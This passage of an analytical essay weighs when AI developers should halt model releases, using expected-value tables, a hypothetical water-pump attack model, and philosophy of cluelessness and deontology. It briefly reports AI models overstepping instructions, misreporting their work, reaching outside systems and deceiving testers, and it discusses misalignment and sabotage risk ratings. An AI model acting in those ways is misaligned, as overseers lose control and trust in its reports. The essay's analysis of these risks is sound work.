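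People also have to know that AI was responsible. If attackers use a company's own service, its records may show what the model did. After an attack with a downloaded model, investigators might find only the damaged pumps and never learn that a model helped.

Suppose an accident meets all the conditions and kills 10,000 people, and that without it there would be a 10% chance of a later catastrophe that kills ten million. The accident would save lives on average if it lowered that chance by more than 0.1 percentage points, since 0.1% of ten million is 10,000. That is a small reduction, so the deaths alone do not refute the argument for letting the accident happen. But an accident could also raise the chance of the later catastrophe, for instance if frightened governments raced to build stronger AI for their own defence. Someone who wants to let it happen would need good evidence that it would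 reduce the danger, and no such evidence exists before the event.

Warnings are better when they come without deaths. The Hugging Face break-in was a real failure, and within weeks OpenAI had paused training, extended its monitoring and begun rewriting its safety rules. The public also learned from the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra that a leading company had built a model that overstepped its instructions and misreported what it did. A developer that explains why it stopped a release can therefore provide some of the warning an accident would, though perhaps with less political force.

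Sterri and Skjelbred also doubt that it is ethical to make serious harm much more likely in order to win support for a policy that may never pass and may not be needed. They add that people who did nothing to prevent an accident will not be convincing when they use it to argue for safety.

In a reply in *Philosophy of AI*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne deny that they support causing accidents or allowing them in the morally relevant sense. They propose preparing for the moment after an accident, so that people who want a ban can use the shock to change policy. This answers the ethical objection, but it also means the proposal gives nobody a reason to release a dangerous model, since people can prevent every accident they foresee and still be ready to act on those that happen anyway.

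#### Lost jobs as a warning

Sterri and Skjelbred suggest that mass unemployment could serve as a warning about AI without an accident. If AI replaced many workers quickly, the resulting anger could unite labour movements behind an international ban on frontier AI research. Companies could hardly dismiss mass unemployment as a fault they would soon fix. On this view, holding back useful models might delay the backlash, and in the short run it might even be better to speed up automation. They admit that the strategy is ethically dubious. It could also increase other dangers by leaving more skilled people willing to misuse AI, or by bringing to power authoritarian governments that would not cooperate on a ban.

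Cappelen and colleagues know of no good example of workers' unrest permanently ending automation in an industry. The Luddites, who fought textile machines in nineteenth-century England, failed. A New Jersey law partly inspired by fears of automation still forbids drivers to pump their own petrol, but that is a very small victory. Unrest in one country also puts little pressure on the government of another, which could gain an economic lead by continuing. AI becomes harder to withdraw as businesses use it more widely, so the deployment that was supposed to provoke a ban could make the ban impossible to carry out.

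## How can the harm be weighed against the costs of stopping?

Withdrawing the water model would cause some small losses that are almost certain, in exchange for a lower chance of disaster. An expected value calculation puts the two on one scale by multiplying each outcome by its probability. It takes five inputs, each covering one month:

- *p*: the probability that releasing the model leads to the disaster
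- *L*: the number of lives the disaster would cost
- *s*: the share of that risk the halt removes, after allowing for attackers who switch to another model
- *C*: the ordinary costs of the halt, expressed in lives
- *q*: the probability that the halt itself brings about an equally large disaster, for instance because engineers miss a flaw they would have found

On average the halt saves *s·p·L* lives. It costs *C* lives in ordinary ways and another *q·L* through the risk it adds. Halting is therefore better than releasing when

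*s·p·L > C + q·L*

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the disaster would kill 1,000,000 people, and the release has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing it each month. A full halt removes 30% of that risk, has ordinary costs equal to 10 lives, and adds a 1 in 100,000 chance of disaster. Some of the ordinary costs will be money. If a government values preventing one death at $10 million, for example, $100 million of lost work counts as 10 lives.

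| Lives per month, on average | Full halt | Full halt, *s* halved | Limited release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the risk removed (*s*) | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Saved by reducing the risk (*s·p·L*) | 30 | 15 | 25 |
| Ordinary costs (*C*) | 10 | 10 | 3 |
| Lost through added risk (*q·L*) | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Net result compared with full release | +10 | −5 | +17 |

The full halt saves 30 lives and causes 20 deaths. It can stop being worthwhile if twice as many attackers' plans survive the switch to another model as the company hoped. Here, that happens once *s* falls below 0.2. With the other inputs unchanged, the halt also stops being worthwhile if *p* is below 1 in 15,000 or *q* is above 1 in 50,000.

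The limited release to utilities and their software suppliers removes slightly less of the risk than a full halt, but the engineers keep their tool, so ordinary losses are only 3 lives and the added risk is half as large (1 in 200,000). A full halt would save 5 more lives than the limited release but lose 12 more, so it is better only if *p* is above about 1 in 4,200. A company that compared only a full halt with a full release would choose the halt, even though the limited release is better than both.

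### When the loss is very large

Dividing both sides of the formula by *L* gives *s·p > C/L + q*. As *L* grows, *C/L* shrinks towards zero, and the decision depends increasingly on whether the halt removes more catastrophic risk than it adds.

In the example, *s·p* is 3 in 100,000 and *q* is 1 in 100,000. If the disaster would kill all eight billion people, the halt would be worthwhile even if its ordinary harms amounted to 10,000 lives a month. If *q* were 4 in 100,000, the halt would be a mistake however many people the disaster would kill. A larger *L* also increases the expected harm from the risk that the halt adds, so an adviser can't win the argument just by naming a larger disaster. The Pascalian reasoning that worried Häggström was weak because it allowed this.

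If the disaster would be smaller, the ordinary harms of stopping can outweigh the benefit. For a disaster that would kill 100,000 people, the full halt would save 3 lives a month but cause 11 deaths. It would break even if the disaster would kill 500,000.

Without *q*, a large enough *L* always favours stopping. For the risk of extinction, the calculation therefore depends most on *q*, which is also the input with the least evidence behind it. Nobody has measured whether a wider gap between internal and public models, or slower defensive work, makes a catastrophe more likely.

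### What it is worth to wait

So far *p* has been a single number, but the adviser may be unsure whether the model is dangerous at all. Suppose there is a 10% chance that it can find the kind of flaw an attacker needs, in which case *p* is 1 in 1,000, and a 90% chance that it cannot, in which case *p* is zero. The average is still 1 in 10,000. Suppose also that a one-month test would show whether the model can find such a flaw.

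| Net lives saved per month, compared with releasing | Model is dangerous (10%) | Model is harmless (90%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release permanently | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Halt permanently | +280 | −20 | +10 |
| Halt only if the test shows danger | +280 | 0 | +28 |

A permanent halt saves a net 10 lives a month on average, because the large gain when the model is dangerous outweighs the frequent small loss when it is harmless. Once the test has shown whether the model is dangerous, the company can avoid that loss, and the average gain rises to 28 lives a month.

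Real tests are imperfect. If the test missed half of all dangerous models and wrongly flagged a tenth of the harmless ones, acting on its results would gain about 12 lives a month, barely more than halting permanently without a test would.

In this example, pausing for the month of the test is an easy decision because the pause gains 10 lives on average. The decision is harder if the chance that the model is dangerous is only 2%. The pause then saves 6 lives but loses 20, a net loss of 14. After the test, knowing whether the model is dangerous gains 5.6 lives a month, so the pause is worthwhile if the company can use the result for at least three months. If a rival will release an equally capable model two months after the test, pausing would lose more lives than the result could gain.

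A company that keeps the model on its own servers may be able to avoid this loss by releasing the model while testing it, then withdrawing it if the result is bad. This is better than pausing in the 2% case, but in the 10% case the month of exposure is so dangerous that pausing is better.

Publishing the weights removes this option, because the company cannot take them back if the test shows danger. It must either pause before publication or give up the benefit of the test. Waiting also delays the benefits of open weights that Tse and colleagues list, such as outside scrutiny and a wider distribution of power. These belong in *C* but are difficult to express in lives.

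Economists call the ability to decide later a real option. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) applies the idea to firms deciding whether to adopt AI. A firm can commit now, wait, or pay for a small pilot. Waiting is valuable because the firm learns more before spending money it cannot recover. The paper repeats Adner and Levinthal's warning that not every delay is a real option. The firm must have a credible right to act later, limited losses in the meantime, and a genuine decision still to make.

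That last condition is a useful check on a proposed pause. The test has no value for this decision if the company would release the water model, or a government would keep the halt in place, whatever the result. A limited release can serve as the pilot, because engineers at the utilities would soon learn how well the model finds flaws in pump controllers.

### Measurements and guesses

The company can measure part of *C* from its usage records and by asking customers what they lost during an interruption. Testers can get a rough idea of *s* by comparing the model with its rivals. For *p*, they can measure whether the model finds the flaw, but they have to guess how many groups would use it to attack a city.

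Even tests of capability are becoming less informative. In its August report on an unreleased model, Anthropic was less confident in its assessment than before because its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities" (quoted in Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026).

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) shows how much guesswork remains even for cyberattacks, where the data are relatively good. It estimates harm as the number of attempts, times the chance of success, times the damage per success, then multiplies the result by a factor for the form of release. The factor is 1 for access through a public API, below 1 for vetted access, and can be above 1 for open weights. A factor of 0.75 for vetted access would correspond to an *s* of 0.25, provided the factor accounted for attackers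 switching to other models.

The best-supported number in Anterola and colleagues' model is the total annual damage from cybercrime, about $500 billion, with a 90% range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. An analyst who started instead from the losses reported to the FBI in 2024, $16.6 billion, would use a figure about one-thirtieth as large. Anterola and colleagues have the weakest evidence for the factors that represent the form of release, which matter most when choosing between a full halt and a limited one. They describe their values as illustrative and do not offer the calculation as a way to decide on releases. For biological weapons, they found too little evidence to propose a number.

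Insurers might be able to estimate *L*. The US government has for years required them to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. If several insurers priced the same attack on a city's pumps, their estimates would at least show how much informed people disagree about the damage.

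#### Reporting a range

When the inputs are guesses, a single result such as "+10 lives" looks more certain than it is. Showing how the result changes across plausible values is more honest. The following table varies *p* and *s*, while deaths from a full halt stay at 20 a month.

| Net lives saved per month | *s* = 0.1 | *s* = 0.3 | *s* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *p* = 1 in 100,000 | −19 | −17 | −15 |
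| *p* = 1 in 10,000 | −10 | +10 | +30 |
| *p* = 1 in 1,000 | +80 | +280 | +480 |

If all nine cases are equally likely, the halt saves 91 lives a month on average, but in four of the cases it does more harm than good. The whole gain comes from the bottom row, since the other six cases add up to a small loss. The company should therefore spend its time finding out whether *p* could be as high as 1 in 1,000. People who object to deciding by calculation can still use such a table to see which input they disagree about.

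The inputs may also rise and fall together. A model far ahead of its rivals gives attackers more help, which raises *p*, and leaves them without a good substitute, which raises *s*. Treating the two as independent would underweight the bottom right corner of the table.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes how to do this with continuous ranges. Experts estimate each input and say how unsure they are. A computer then repeatedly draws a random value for each input from its range and calculates the result, a technique called Monte Carlo simulation. Decision-makers can use the resulting distribution to see how often halting is the better choice.

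An average can also hide how bad the worst outcomes are. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) notes that rare, catastrophic attacks probably account for much of the expected damage, and that decision-makers may prefer to know the probability of harm above a certain amount. Its estimates also show how scarce expert judgement is, because the researchers consulted human experts on how much AI would help attackers in only one of their attack scenarios and used language models to simulate experts for the rest.

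### How a developer weighs its own risks

Anthropic's safety policy requires it to explain whether the benefits of its models justify their risks, and why. The company publishes this explanation every three to six months rather than with each release. The first, in the February *Risk Report* (2026), covers the whole company. For example, it describes the risk of sabotage by AI models as "very low but not negligible", and the risk of new biological or chemical weapons as low but substantially uncertain.

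Anthropic concluded that its work so far passed "a societal cost-benefit test" because the work kept it in a position to do beneficial things, such as developing safety methods that rivals might copy and advising governments. It counted the value of remaining a leading AI company as the benefit, whereas the formula counts what users lose when a particular model is unavailable. Anthropic gave no numbers for either side, so a reader cannot tell how much higher the risk would have to be before the answer changed. It does sometimes roughly estimate expected damage when choosing which threats to study.

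Some of the ratings rest on little data. Most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work had become so easy that they no longer distinguished between models. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the company therefore based its rating for automated research mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

The August report came closer to a calculation. *making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on LessWrong, explains how Anthropic divided the risk from misaligned models into several types. For each type, it multiplied the chance that the problem exists, the harm it would cause and the share of that harm that safeguards would not prevent. But Anthropic rated these terms in words, not numbers, so the product can't be calculated or compared with a benefit. For misalignment that is widespread but undetected, it rated the chance "very low" and the unprevented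 share "somewhat low", and the post found no rating for the harm.

The August report did give numbers for new biological weapons, and *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays and criticises those estimates. Anthropic put the chance that a given well-resourced group would try to build such a weapon at 1–10%, the chance that an attempt would succeed at 1–10%, and the chance that someone would then use or accidentally release the weapon at 5–20% per decade. Multiplying these gives between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for one group. The overall range was 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which corresponds to ten such groups.

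The top of that range is 400 times the bottom. Mowshowitz thinks even the top is too low, given how often countries have pursued such weapons and how often accidents happen. He also points out that the chance of success should depend on how much AI helps. To get *p* for a particular release, an analyst would have to estimate that chance with and without the model and take the difference.

Anthropic again concluded that it passed a cost-benefit test. "They would think that," Mowshowitz writes, though he praises the company for disclosing so much. He finds it odd that the report leaves cyberattacks out of its main threats. The published analysis therefore did not weigh the danger that led to the halts of both Mythos Preview and Fable 5.

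### A model of the defenders' head start

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the formula. It compares releasing an AI model to everyone, giving it to defenders first and withholding it from both sides. In the paper's model, defenders must find a flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it, while attackers only have to find the flaw and write code that exploits it. Each step has some chance of succeeding each week, and a better AI model raises that chance.

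The average time for a step is one divided by its weekly chance of success. With their estimates for Mythos Preview and its predecessor Opus 4.6, the race over a single flaw looks like this:

| Who gets Mythos Preview | Weeks until attackers can exploit the flaw | Weeks until defenders ship a patch |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 7 | 10 |
| Defenders only | 12 | 10 |
| Nobody | 12 | 13 |

On average, defenders finish first only when they alone have the new model. Users then need up to nine more weeks to install the patch, and attackers can learn from the patch itself, so the best head start is longer than the table suggests. For Mythos Preview, Landolt and colleagues calculate a best head start of 24 weeks when attackers and defenders are racing over two flaws. That head start would make attacks about a fifth less frequent than they would be with an immediate public release.

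Giving defenders early access was the best choice in 80–95% of the simulations, depending on the model. That result is less solid than it sounds, because the weekly chances came from GPT-5.1 playing five expert roles. The simulations account for disagreement among those roles but not for a mistake they all share.

The 168-day head start also depends on the cost of delay. Landolt and colleagues found no public data on this cost, so they tried a range of values and picked one for which the choice was not obvious. A higher cost would shorten the head start. Their model has no equivalent of *q* and covers only damage from software flaws.

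The model also leaves out the option of releasing a version with safeguards, which is how Anthropic ended the head start after nine weeks. It leaves out competing developers too, so attackers keep using the older system until the developer releases the new one and can never switch to a rival's. If a rival released an equally capable system after three months, the defenders' advantage would end about halfway through the recommended 24 weeks.

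## Must the decision rest on a concrete mechanism?

An expected value calculation has room for any effect to which somebody can attach a number, including effects that nobody can trace. Suppose two advisers disagree about how much to put into it. The first wants to count every consequence of withdrawing the water model, however remote. For example, the withdrawal might make later governments bolder about restricting technology, and that might make a catastrophe in 2050 slightly more or less likely. The second thinks a company should halt a model only if someone can name a plausible mechanism by which it would do harm, and show that the halt would interrupt it. This adviser gives remote effects little weight unless they have a mechanism too. (A mechanism here is much the same as a harm pathway, but the word also covers the ways in which a halt can do harm.)

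The case for the first view is that a death in 2050 is as bad as a death next month, even if nobody can say in advance how it will happen. Leaving out an effect is the same as guessing that its size is zero. The first adviser can still give a very unlikely effect very little weight.

### Reasons to ask for a mechanism

The second adviser's main reason is that other people can check a mechanism. Knowing the mechanism also often reveals a remedy milder than a halt. Once Anthropic knew that a setup error had let its models reach outside systems, it could isolate its tests properly. Someone who knew only that the models were dangerous would have had no reason to try that before withdrawing them.

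A concrete mechanism also makes it easier to say when the halt should end. If the company withdraws the water model because its filter fails, it can bring the model back once a new filter passes the same tests. By contrast, one US official said in June 2026 that the government would first have to harden its own systems, a condition with no obvious finishing point.

People can agree on a mechanism even if they disagree widely about how bad its results would be. If one person counts 10¹⁶ future people and another counts only the eight billion now alive, the first will rate the loss from human extinction more than a million times higher. Both can still accept that an attacker who controls a city's water pumps can leave it without water.

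Some philosophers also refuse to combine many people's small claims into one large claim. Curran (2022), in *Longtermism, Aggregation, and Catastrophic Risk*, argues that on such views, people typically have only an extremely weak claim to be helped by long-term efforts to reduce catastrophic risk. Suppose the water model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster that kills one million people in a country of 100 million. Each resident's risk is then one in a million, which these philosophers may consider too small to justify taking the engineers' tool away. But if we know the mechanism, and it threatens only the two million people living in a few cities with exposed controllers, each of them faces a risk of 1 in 20,000. Their claim is 50 times stronger, although the expected number of deaths is the same.

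People who have already made up their minds can easily invent remote effects to support their position. A developer can nearly always claim that its release keeps responsible people at the front of the field. Anthropic, for example, counted its own leading position as a benefit of its work. Opponents can argue almost as a matter of course that a release brings a dangerous future closer. Such claims may be sincere and even true, but people with a stake in the answer will more readily think of the ones that suit them.

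### The same demand on both sides

Demanding a mechanism only from people who want to stop a release would be unfair. The costs of stopping can be just as speculative as the dangers, so claims about those costs need a mechanism too.

| Claim | Proposed mechanism | How well it meets the demand |
|---|---|---|
| A halt leaves software flaws open | Engineers lose a tool and miss flaws that attackers find by other means | Well, since Project Glasswing showed how many real flaws defenders find with such a tool |
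| A halt discourages people from reporting flaws | Researchers fear that a report will take a useful product away | Partly, since the steps are clear but the evidence is thin |
| A halt costs lives by delaying superintelligence | The halted model would have sped up research that leads to cures | Poorly, since the developer can usually keep using the model for research |
| A release speeds up a dangerous race | Rivals use the model for their own research or train on its outputs | Partly, since the steps are clear but the size of the effect is unknown |
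| A release makes society careless about AI | None | Not at all |

Of the three claims about the harm a halt would do, the one about superintelligence involves by far the most lives but has the weakest mechanism. The second adviser would give it little weight until someone showed which research the halt had stopped. In a full count, the number of lives could make up for the weak mechanism.

### Effects that could swing either way

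Counting all the consequences of a decision is difficult even when everyone is impartial. In 2000 the philosopher James Lenman argued that people have no idea what most of the consequences of their acts will be, so a morality based only on consequences cannot guide anyone. Philosophers call this problem cluelessness.

In *Cluelessness* (2016), Hilary Greaves illustrates it with someone who helps an old lady across a road, which slightly delays other people on their way home. Some of them will conceive a child that day, and a delay of a few seconds changes which child they have. Everything that child and its descendants do is then partly a consequence of helping the lady.

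Such effects grow over time as more people are born who would not otherwise have existed. The good and bad effects are also unlikely to cancel out exactly. Suppose an act has 10,000 unforeseen effects, each equally likely to end a life or save one. The total will be, on average, about 80 lives away from zero in either direction. If a company expects a halt to save 10 lives, effects like these could easily determine whether it saves any overall.

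Greaves argues that the unforeseeable effects of helping an old lady across the road should not affect the decision to help her. For every story in which helping her leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally probable one in which not helping her does, so these possibilities cancel out when we compare the expected value of the two choices.

Her argument relies on giving equal probability to possibilities that the evidence does not distinguish. Lenman rejects that principle, and it does give inconsistent answers in some cases. If you know only that somebody will draw a book from a shelf, you could divide the possibilities into red and not red, which gives red a 50% chance, or into ten colours, which gives it 10%. Greaves replies that the principle can fail for the books and still hold for possibilities as closely matched as the two stories about the dictator.

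She sees a more serious problem when there are real reasons on both sides and no clear way to weigh them. Giving out bed nets to prevent malaria saves children's lives, but it may also change population size. There are serious arguments both that a larger population does good and that it does harm. Those arguments rest on different evidence, so unlike in the dictator case, nobody can cancel one against the other.

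Many remote effects of halting an AI model are like this. A halt may warn the public about a technology or keep it out of public view, and it may slow a race between developers or let a less careful one take the lead. Suppose the first adviser can say only that these effects change the chance of human extinction by between −1 in 10,000 and +1 in 10,000. With eight billion lives at stake, the halt could on average save as many as 800,000 lives or lose as many. A foreseeable gain of 10 lives is too small to matter against a range that wide, so the adviser can't tell from the full count whether to halt.

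#### Leaving out what nobody can compare

Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025), in *Bracketing Cluelessness*, work out what setting such effects aside would mean. They represent a person's uncertainty as a set of probabilities instead of a single one. They count one option as at least as good as another only if it is at least as good under every probability in the set.

In one example, a donor chooses between a charity that provides bed nets and one that grants wishes to seriously ill children. The nets are worth 10 to one child, and a wish is worth 1 to another. Future generations get −100 if resources run out and +50 if they do not. The chance that resources run out is 30% if the donor pays for the wish, but anywhere from 30% to 80% if the donor pays for the nets.

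| Value of the donation | Nets | Wish |
|---|---|---|
| To the child | 10 | 1 |
| To future generations, on average | −70 to 5 | 5 |
| Total | −60 to 15 | 6 |

Neither choice is better under every probability, so comparing their total effects doesn't settle which is better. If the donor leaves out future generations because the effects on them are unclear, the nets are better by 10 to 1. Kollin and colleagues call leaving them out this way "bracketing".

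Bracketing can lead someone to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. A person who kept trading according to those preferences could give up something of value at each step and end up back where they started. Kollin and colleagues propose a way of choosing over a whole series of decisions that avoids such losses.

Bracketing also does not automatically favour the second adviser. An effect can have a clear mechanism and still be impossible to weigh if another mechanism has the opposite effect. A person who is clueless about extinction would have to leave extinction out even when considering a halt meant to prevent it.

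#### What counts as a mechanism?

Friederich (2025), in *Causation, Cluelessness, and the Long Term*, offers a way to recognise remote effects that people can safely ignore, based on how sensitive the causal link is to circumstances. A light switch turns on a lamp whatever the weather and whoever is in the room, so that link is insensitive. The link between helping the old lady and a particular man being alive thirty years later is extremely sensitive, because countless other events also had to happen exactly as they did.

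A mechanism that justifies a halt should be more like the light switch, in that it should hold under almost any circumstances. For example, engineers who lose the water model will almost always miss some flaws. But whether one of those flaws helps bring down a government in 2050 depends on too many other things.

A robust link is not enough unless people know whether it leads to benefit or harm. Friederich argues that attempts to improve the distant future are prone to backfiring. Cutting nuclear arsenals could weaken deterrence and make a first strike more likely, and research meant to prevent pandemics could help someone make a biological weapon. Halting or releasing a model to protect future generations could also backfire.

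The first adviser can accept much of this and still hold that every consequence matters. *Clues for Consequentialists* (2014) replies to Lenman that certain patterns of action tend to have better consequences, even though people don't know most of what a single act leads to. Asking for a mechanism may be one of those patterns. If so, the first adviser would ask for one too, because doing so works well over many decisions, but would stop wherever there was good evidence that it did worse than counting every consequence.

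### The Paralysis Argument

MacAskill and Mogensen (2019) argue in *The Paralysis Argument* that cluelessness is a worse problem for people who do not judge acts by their consequences than for people who do.

Most people believe that killing someone is worse than letting someone die, and that a benefit must be larger than a harm to justify it. For example, most would refuse to drive over one person on a narrow path to save five from the incoming tide. MacAskill and Mogensen combine these beliefs with the far-reaching effects of everyday acts. Driving to the supermarket, for instance, changes who is born. An American driver has three or four accidents in a lifetime on average, and about 3 in 1,000 accidents are fatal, so every hundred additional drivers will have about one fatal accident between them.

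The trip presumably prevents about as many deaths as it causes. Suppose it causes 100 and prevents 100, and a death you cause counts twice as much as one you prevent. The trip then scores −100. If you stay at home, other people will still die, but you will only have allowed their deaths. It seems to follow that everyone should do as little as possible. MacAskill and Mogensen consider this absurd and conclude that we must give up some part of the common view.

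The distinction between doing harm and allowing it is a weak reason to withhold a model if remote effects count as harm done. A rule against doing such harm would forbid releasing almost anything, including a spelling checker. It would also forbid withdrawing a model that people already use, because the withdrawal is an act that has remote victims too.

#### Ways out

Lenman would let people ignore effects they cannot foresee. MacAskill and Mogensen reply that no fixed probability can separate foreseeable effects from unforeseeable ones. Suppose a button's chance of killing one person is just low enough to ignore. If you learned that it had the same chance of killing a million people, you would have to reconsider pressing it, so the threshold must depend on the size of the harm.

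Another way to avoid the problem is to excuse harm caused through someone else's free choice. MacAskill and Mogensen imagine an arms trader who can sell weapons to a brutal dictator and knows that a competitor will make the sale otherwise. They think the trader should refuse, even though the civilians will suffer either way. The case applies directly to developers who say that a rival would release the same model anyway. The rival's release would reduce what a halt achieves, but it does not by itself make it acceptable to take part. The comparison is much weaker for an ordinary release, because the trader knows what the dictator will do with the weapons, while most of a developer's customers have harmless aims.

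Unruh (2023), in *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences*, suggests that doing harm is worse than allowing it only when the action raises someone's risk of harm, as judged beforehand. A trip to the supermarket changes who will die, but it gives nobody more reason to fear death, so on this view the constraint against doing harm does not paralyse us by ruling out such everyday acts.

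MacAskill and Mogensen had rejected a similar idea because of a thought experiment about an ambulance whose AI system makes it run over a pedestrian whenever this is necessary to save a greater number of patients on board. They think it would be wrong for a town to use this ambulance, even if everyone in the town would be safer with it. Readers who would accept the ambulance can accept Unruh's solution.

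Her condition fits well with the demand for a mechanism. If controllers in certain cities are exposed, releasing the water model increases the risk to people who live there, and a mechanism shows how. An untraceable effect on the year 2050 doesn't increase the risk to anyone in particular.

*The Paralysis of Deontology?*, a 2021 blog post, considers limiting the strict rule to harm that people intend or use as a means. The shopper may then go, because they intend no traffic deaths. But the driver on the narrow path does not intend to kill the pedestrian either, and most people would still object to the driver going ahead. The limit would also excuse nearly every AI developer, since hardly any intend a catastrophe.

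The blogger suspects that people's intuitions about doing harm mostly depend on how noticeable the victim is. If so, a concrete mechanism may be persuasive partly because it makes the victims easier to picture. That is a reason to be cautious about the second adviser's view, since victims who are hard to picture can suffer just as much.

*Deontology, the paralysis argument and altruistic longtermism* disputes how the paralysis argument weighs harm against good. If bringing about an additional life does ten times as much good as harm, and harm counts five times as much as good, the act is still permissible. The paper also rejects MacAskill and Mogensen's proposed solution, which is to aim at improving the very long-term future, for example by reducing the risk of extinction. MacAskill and Mogensen accept that this is extremely demanding: "your every motion must be at the service of posterity."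 The critic objects that preventing extinction leads to far more people, and so to far more harm, which means the original reasoning would also forbid halting an AI model to save humanity.

### Rules that hold whatever the calculation says

Some acts seem wrong even when a calculation favours them. In *What Deontological Bars?* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander looks for the rules behind this intuition. His clearest example is a rule against assassinating elected leaders, however bad they are. An assassin may be wrong about the consequences. Even a brilliant forecaster who was right should hold back, because far more people think they are brilliant forecasters than really are, and if all of them acted on their forecasts, the country would fall apart or turn into a security state.

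Alexander wrote the essay because people who worry about AI suspect one another of breaking such rules. Some of them support the least irresponsible AI company, hoping it will build superintelligence more safely than its rivals. Opponents think it may be wrong to support any company racing to build something that could end the world. Alexander compares this to a Twitter poll that asked whether you would become a concentration camp guard if you could be 90% as brutal as the average guard. The prisoners would suffer a little less, but taking the job still seems wrong.

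The best rule Alexander can find is not to do what would be bad if everyone did it, unless others already break the norm so that keeping it would put you at a disadvantage. This rule lets Ukraine keep its army, because disarming alone would leave it defenseless against its enemies, but it doesn't let a blogger spread misinformation just because other bloggers do. Tens of thousands of people already work for AI companies, so Alexander thinks a new supporter would not be breaking a norm that still holds. He admits that the same reasoning would allow the slightly less brutal guard to take the job, and he has no solution to this problem.

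One reply is that these rules should refer to what the person believes. The guard knows what the camp is for, but an engineer who thinks a new model is almost certainly safe is not knowingly taking part in anything comparable, even if the engineer is wrong. A colleague who puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% and helps release the model anyway is in a different moral position. On this account, a critic who thinks the engineer is mistaken should argue about the danger rather than accuse the engineer of breaking a rule that applies only to people who share the critic's beliefs.

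A rule that judges people by their beliefs could reward them for not investigating. A company that never tested its water model could sincerely believe it was harmless. The rule therefore also needs a duty to investigate, which should be stricter for those who have the model and can test it.

A rule can also partly replace a concrete mechanism. If a developer decides in advance never to release a model that deceives its testers, whatever the expected benefits, it doesn't have to describe the disaster that the deception might cause. OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra was close to this. An evaluator with access can check whether a model meets such a standard, and the halt can end when it does. But somebody still has to decide how much deception is too much, and that depends on what harm it could do.

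### Dangers that nobody can describe

A chess novice can expect to lose to a grandmaster without being able to predict the winning moves. Similarly, people may have good reason to fear a system more capable than they are without knowing what it would do. If they had to describe its plan first, they could act only on dangers they could imagine. The comparison is imperfect because grandmasters have beaten novices many times, while no AI system has ever taken control of a country. The novice also knows that the grandmaster wants to win, while a model's aims may be harmless. Even so, people's failure to think of a plan is weak evidence that a much more capable system could not find one.

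Häggström points out that people have kept discovering new abilities in frontier models for many months after release, at least since GPT-4 in 2023. Tests cannot cover every situation, so even a thorough search may find no mechanism in a dangerous model.

People can sometimes know that an act is dangerous without knowing how it does harm. MacAskill and Mogensen imagine an illusionist with a sealed machine. You don't know how it works, only that if you press its button, the person in the middle of the front row will die. Pressing it would clearly be wrong. When American health agencies paused the Johnson & Johnson vaccine, they acted on six cases of blood clots and did not first have to explain how the vaccine might cause them. The second adviser should therefore accept strong evidence of a link in place of a mechanism. For an AI model, that evidence might be a pattern of harmful behaviour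 that testers can reproduce but not explain.

A halt may do harm in unexpected ways, just as a release may, so uncertainty about the future is not in itself a reason to halt. *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* argues that possibilities nobody has thought of make estimates of an act's total value severely imprecise, and it applies this argument to work on reducing the risks of AI. Anyone who cites unknown dangers as a reason to halt has to explain why the release is more likely than the halt to produce them. The model's unusual abilities could be one such reason.

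Other harms build up gradually and have no single pathway. If thousands of workers slowly forget how to run water plants by hand, no one step causes a disaster, but every breakdown becomes harder to recover from. Such a harm can still have a mechanism that can be seen across a population, as when economists linked winter deaths in Japan to the price of electricity.

For AI, the greater difficulty is that gradual harms come from many models together, so halting one model would do very little to stop them. Such harms are a better reason for rules that cover all developers than for withdrawing a single model.

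A mechanism without a probability is not enough to decide whether to halt a deployment either, because almost any product has a mechanism by which it could cause a catastrophe. A translation app could mistranslate a message between two presidents, one of them could take it as a threat, and a war could follow. Each step is clear, but the chance of such a war is minute, so the second adviser still has to judge how likely a mechanism is.

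When nobody can estimate a precise probability, it helps to ask whether people understand how the harm would happen and whether the conditions for it are appearing. For example, the water model is becoming more dangerous if utilities are connecting more pump controllers to the internet each month, and the same mechanism deserves less weight if they are moving the controllers to isolated networks.

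### Asking for less detail when more is at stake

A middle position is to require a less detailed mechanism as models become more capable and mistakes become harder to reverse. Halting a small chatbot update would require a complete, tested mechanism, but a rougher account could justify halting a model far more capable than any before it.

A simple probability calculation supports the part about capability. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of being dangerous, and experts searching for a mechanism would find one in 90% of dangerous models and never raise a false alarm. If they find nothing, the chance that the model is dangerous falls to about 0.1%. But if the model is so unfamiliar that they would find a mechanism in only 20% of dangerous cases, finding nothing lowers the chance only to about 0.8%.

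Irreversibility matters because discovering a mechanism later helps little if the company can no longer withdraw the model. The table shows how the requirement might change.

| Model | The company can still withdraw it | The company is about to publish the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Little better than available models | A complete mechanism, with tests of the doubtful steps | A plausible mechanism that starts with users removing the safeguards |
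| Far beyond available models | A type of harm, and a measured ability that would make it possible | A type of harm, and serious doubt about the limits of the model's abilities |

Under this approach, the requirement could shrink as models become more capable, until anyone could halt any deployment. That would bring back the Pascalian reasoning in which naming a large enough harm is sufficient. The requirement needs a minimum that always applies, which could include some observation of the model itself, such as a test result or a pattern of behaviour, and a statement of what finding would end the halt.

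The approach also gives people a reason to exaggerate or play down capability. And a model's general capability is not always enough to decide whether to halt a deployment. The dispute over Fable 5 was about whether Amazon's technique reached the model's strongest skills, and measuring its overall capability could not have resolved that.

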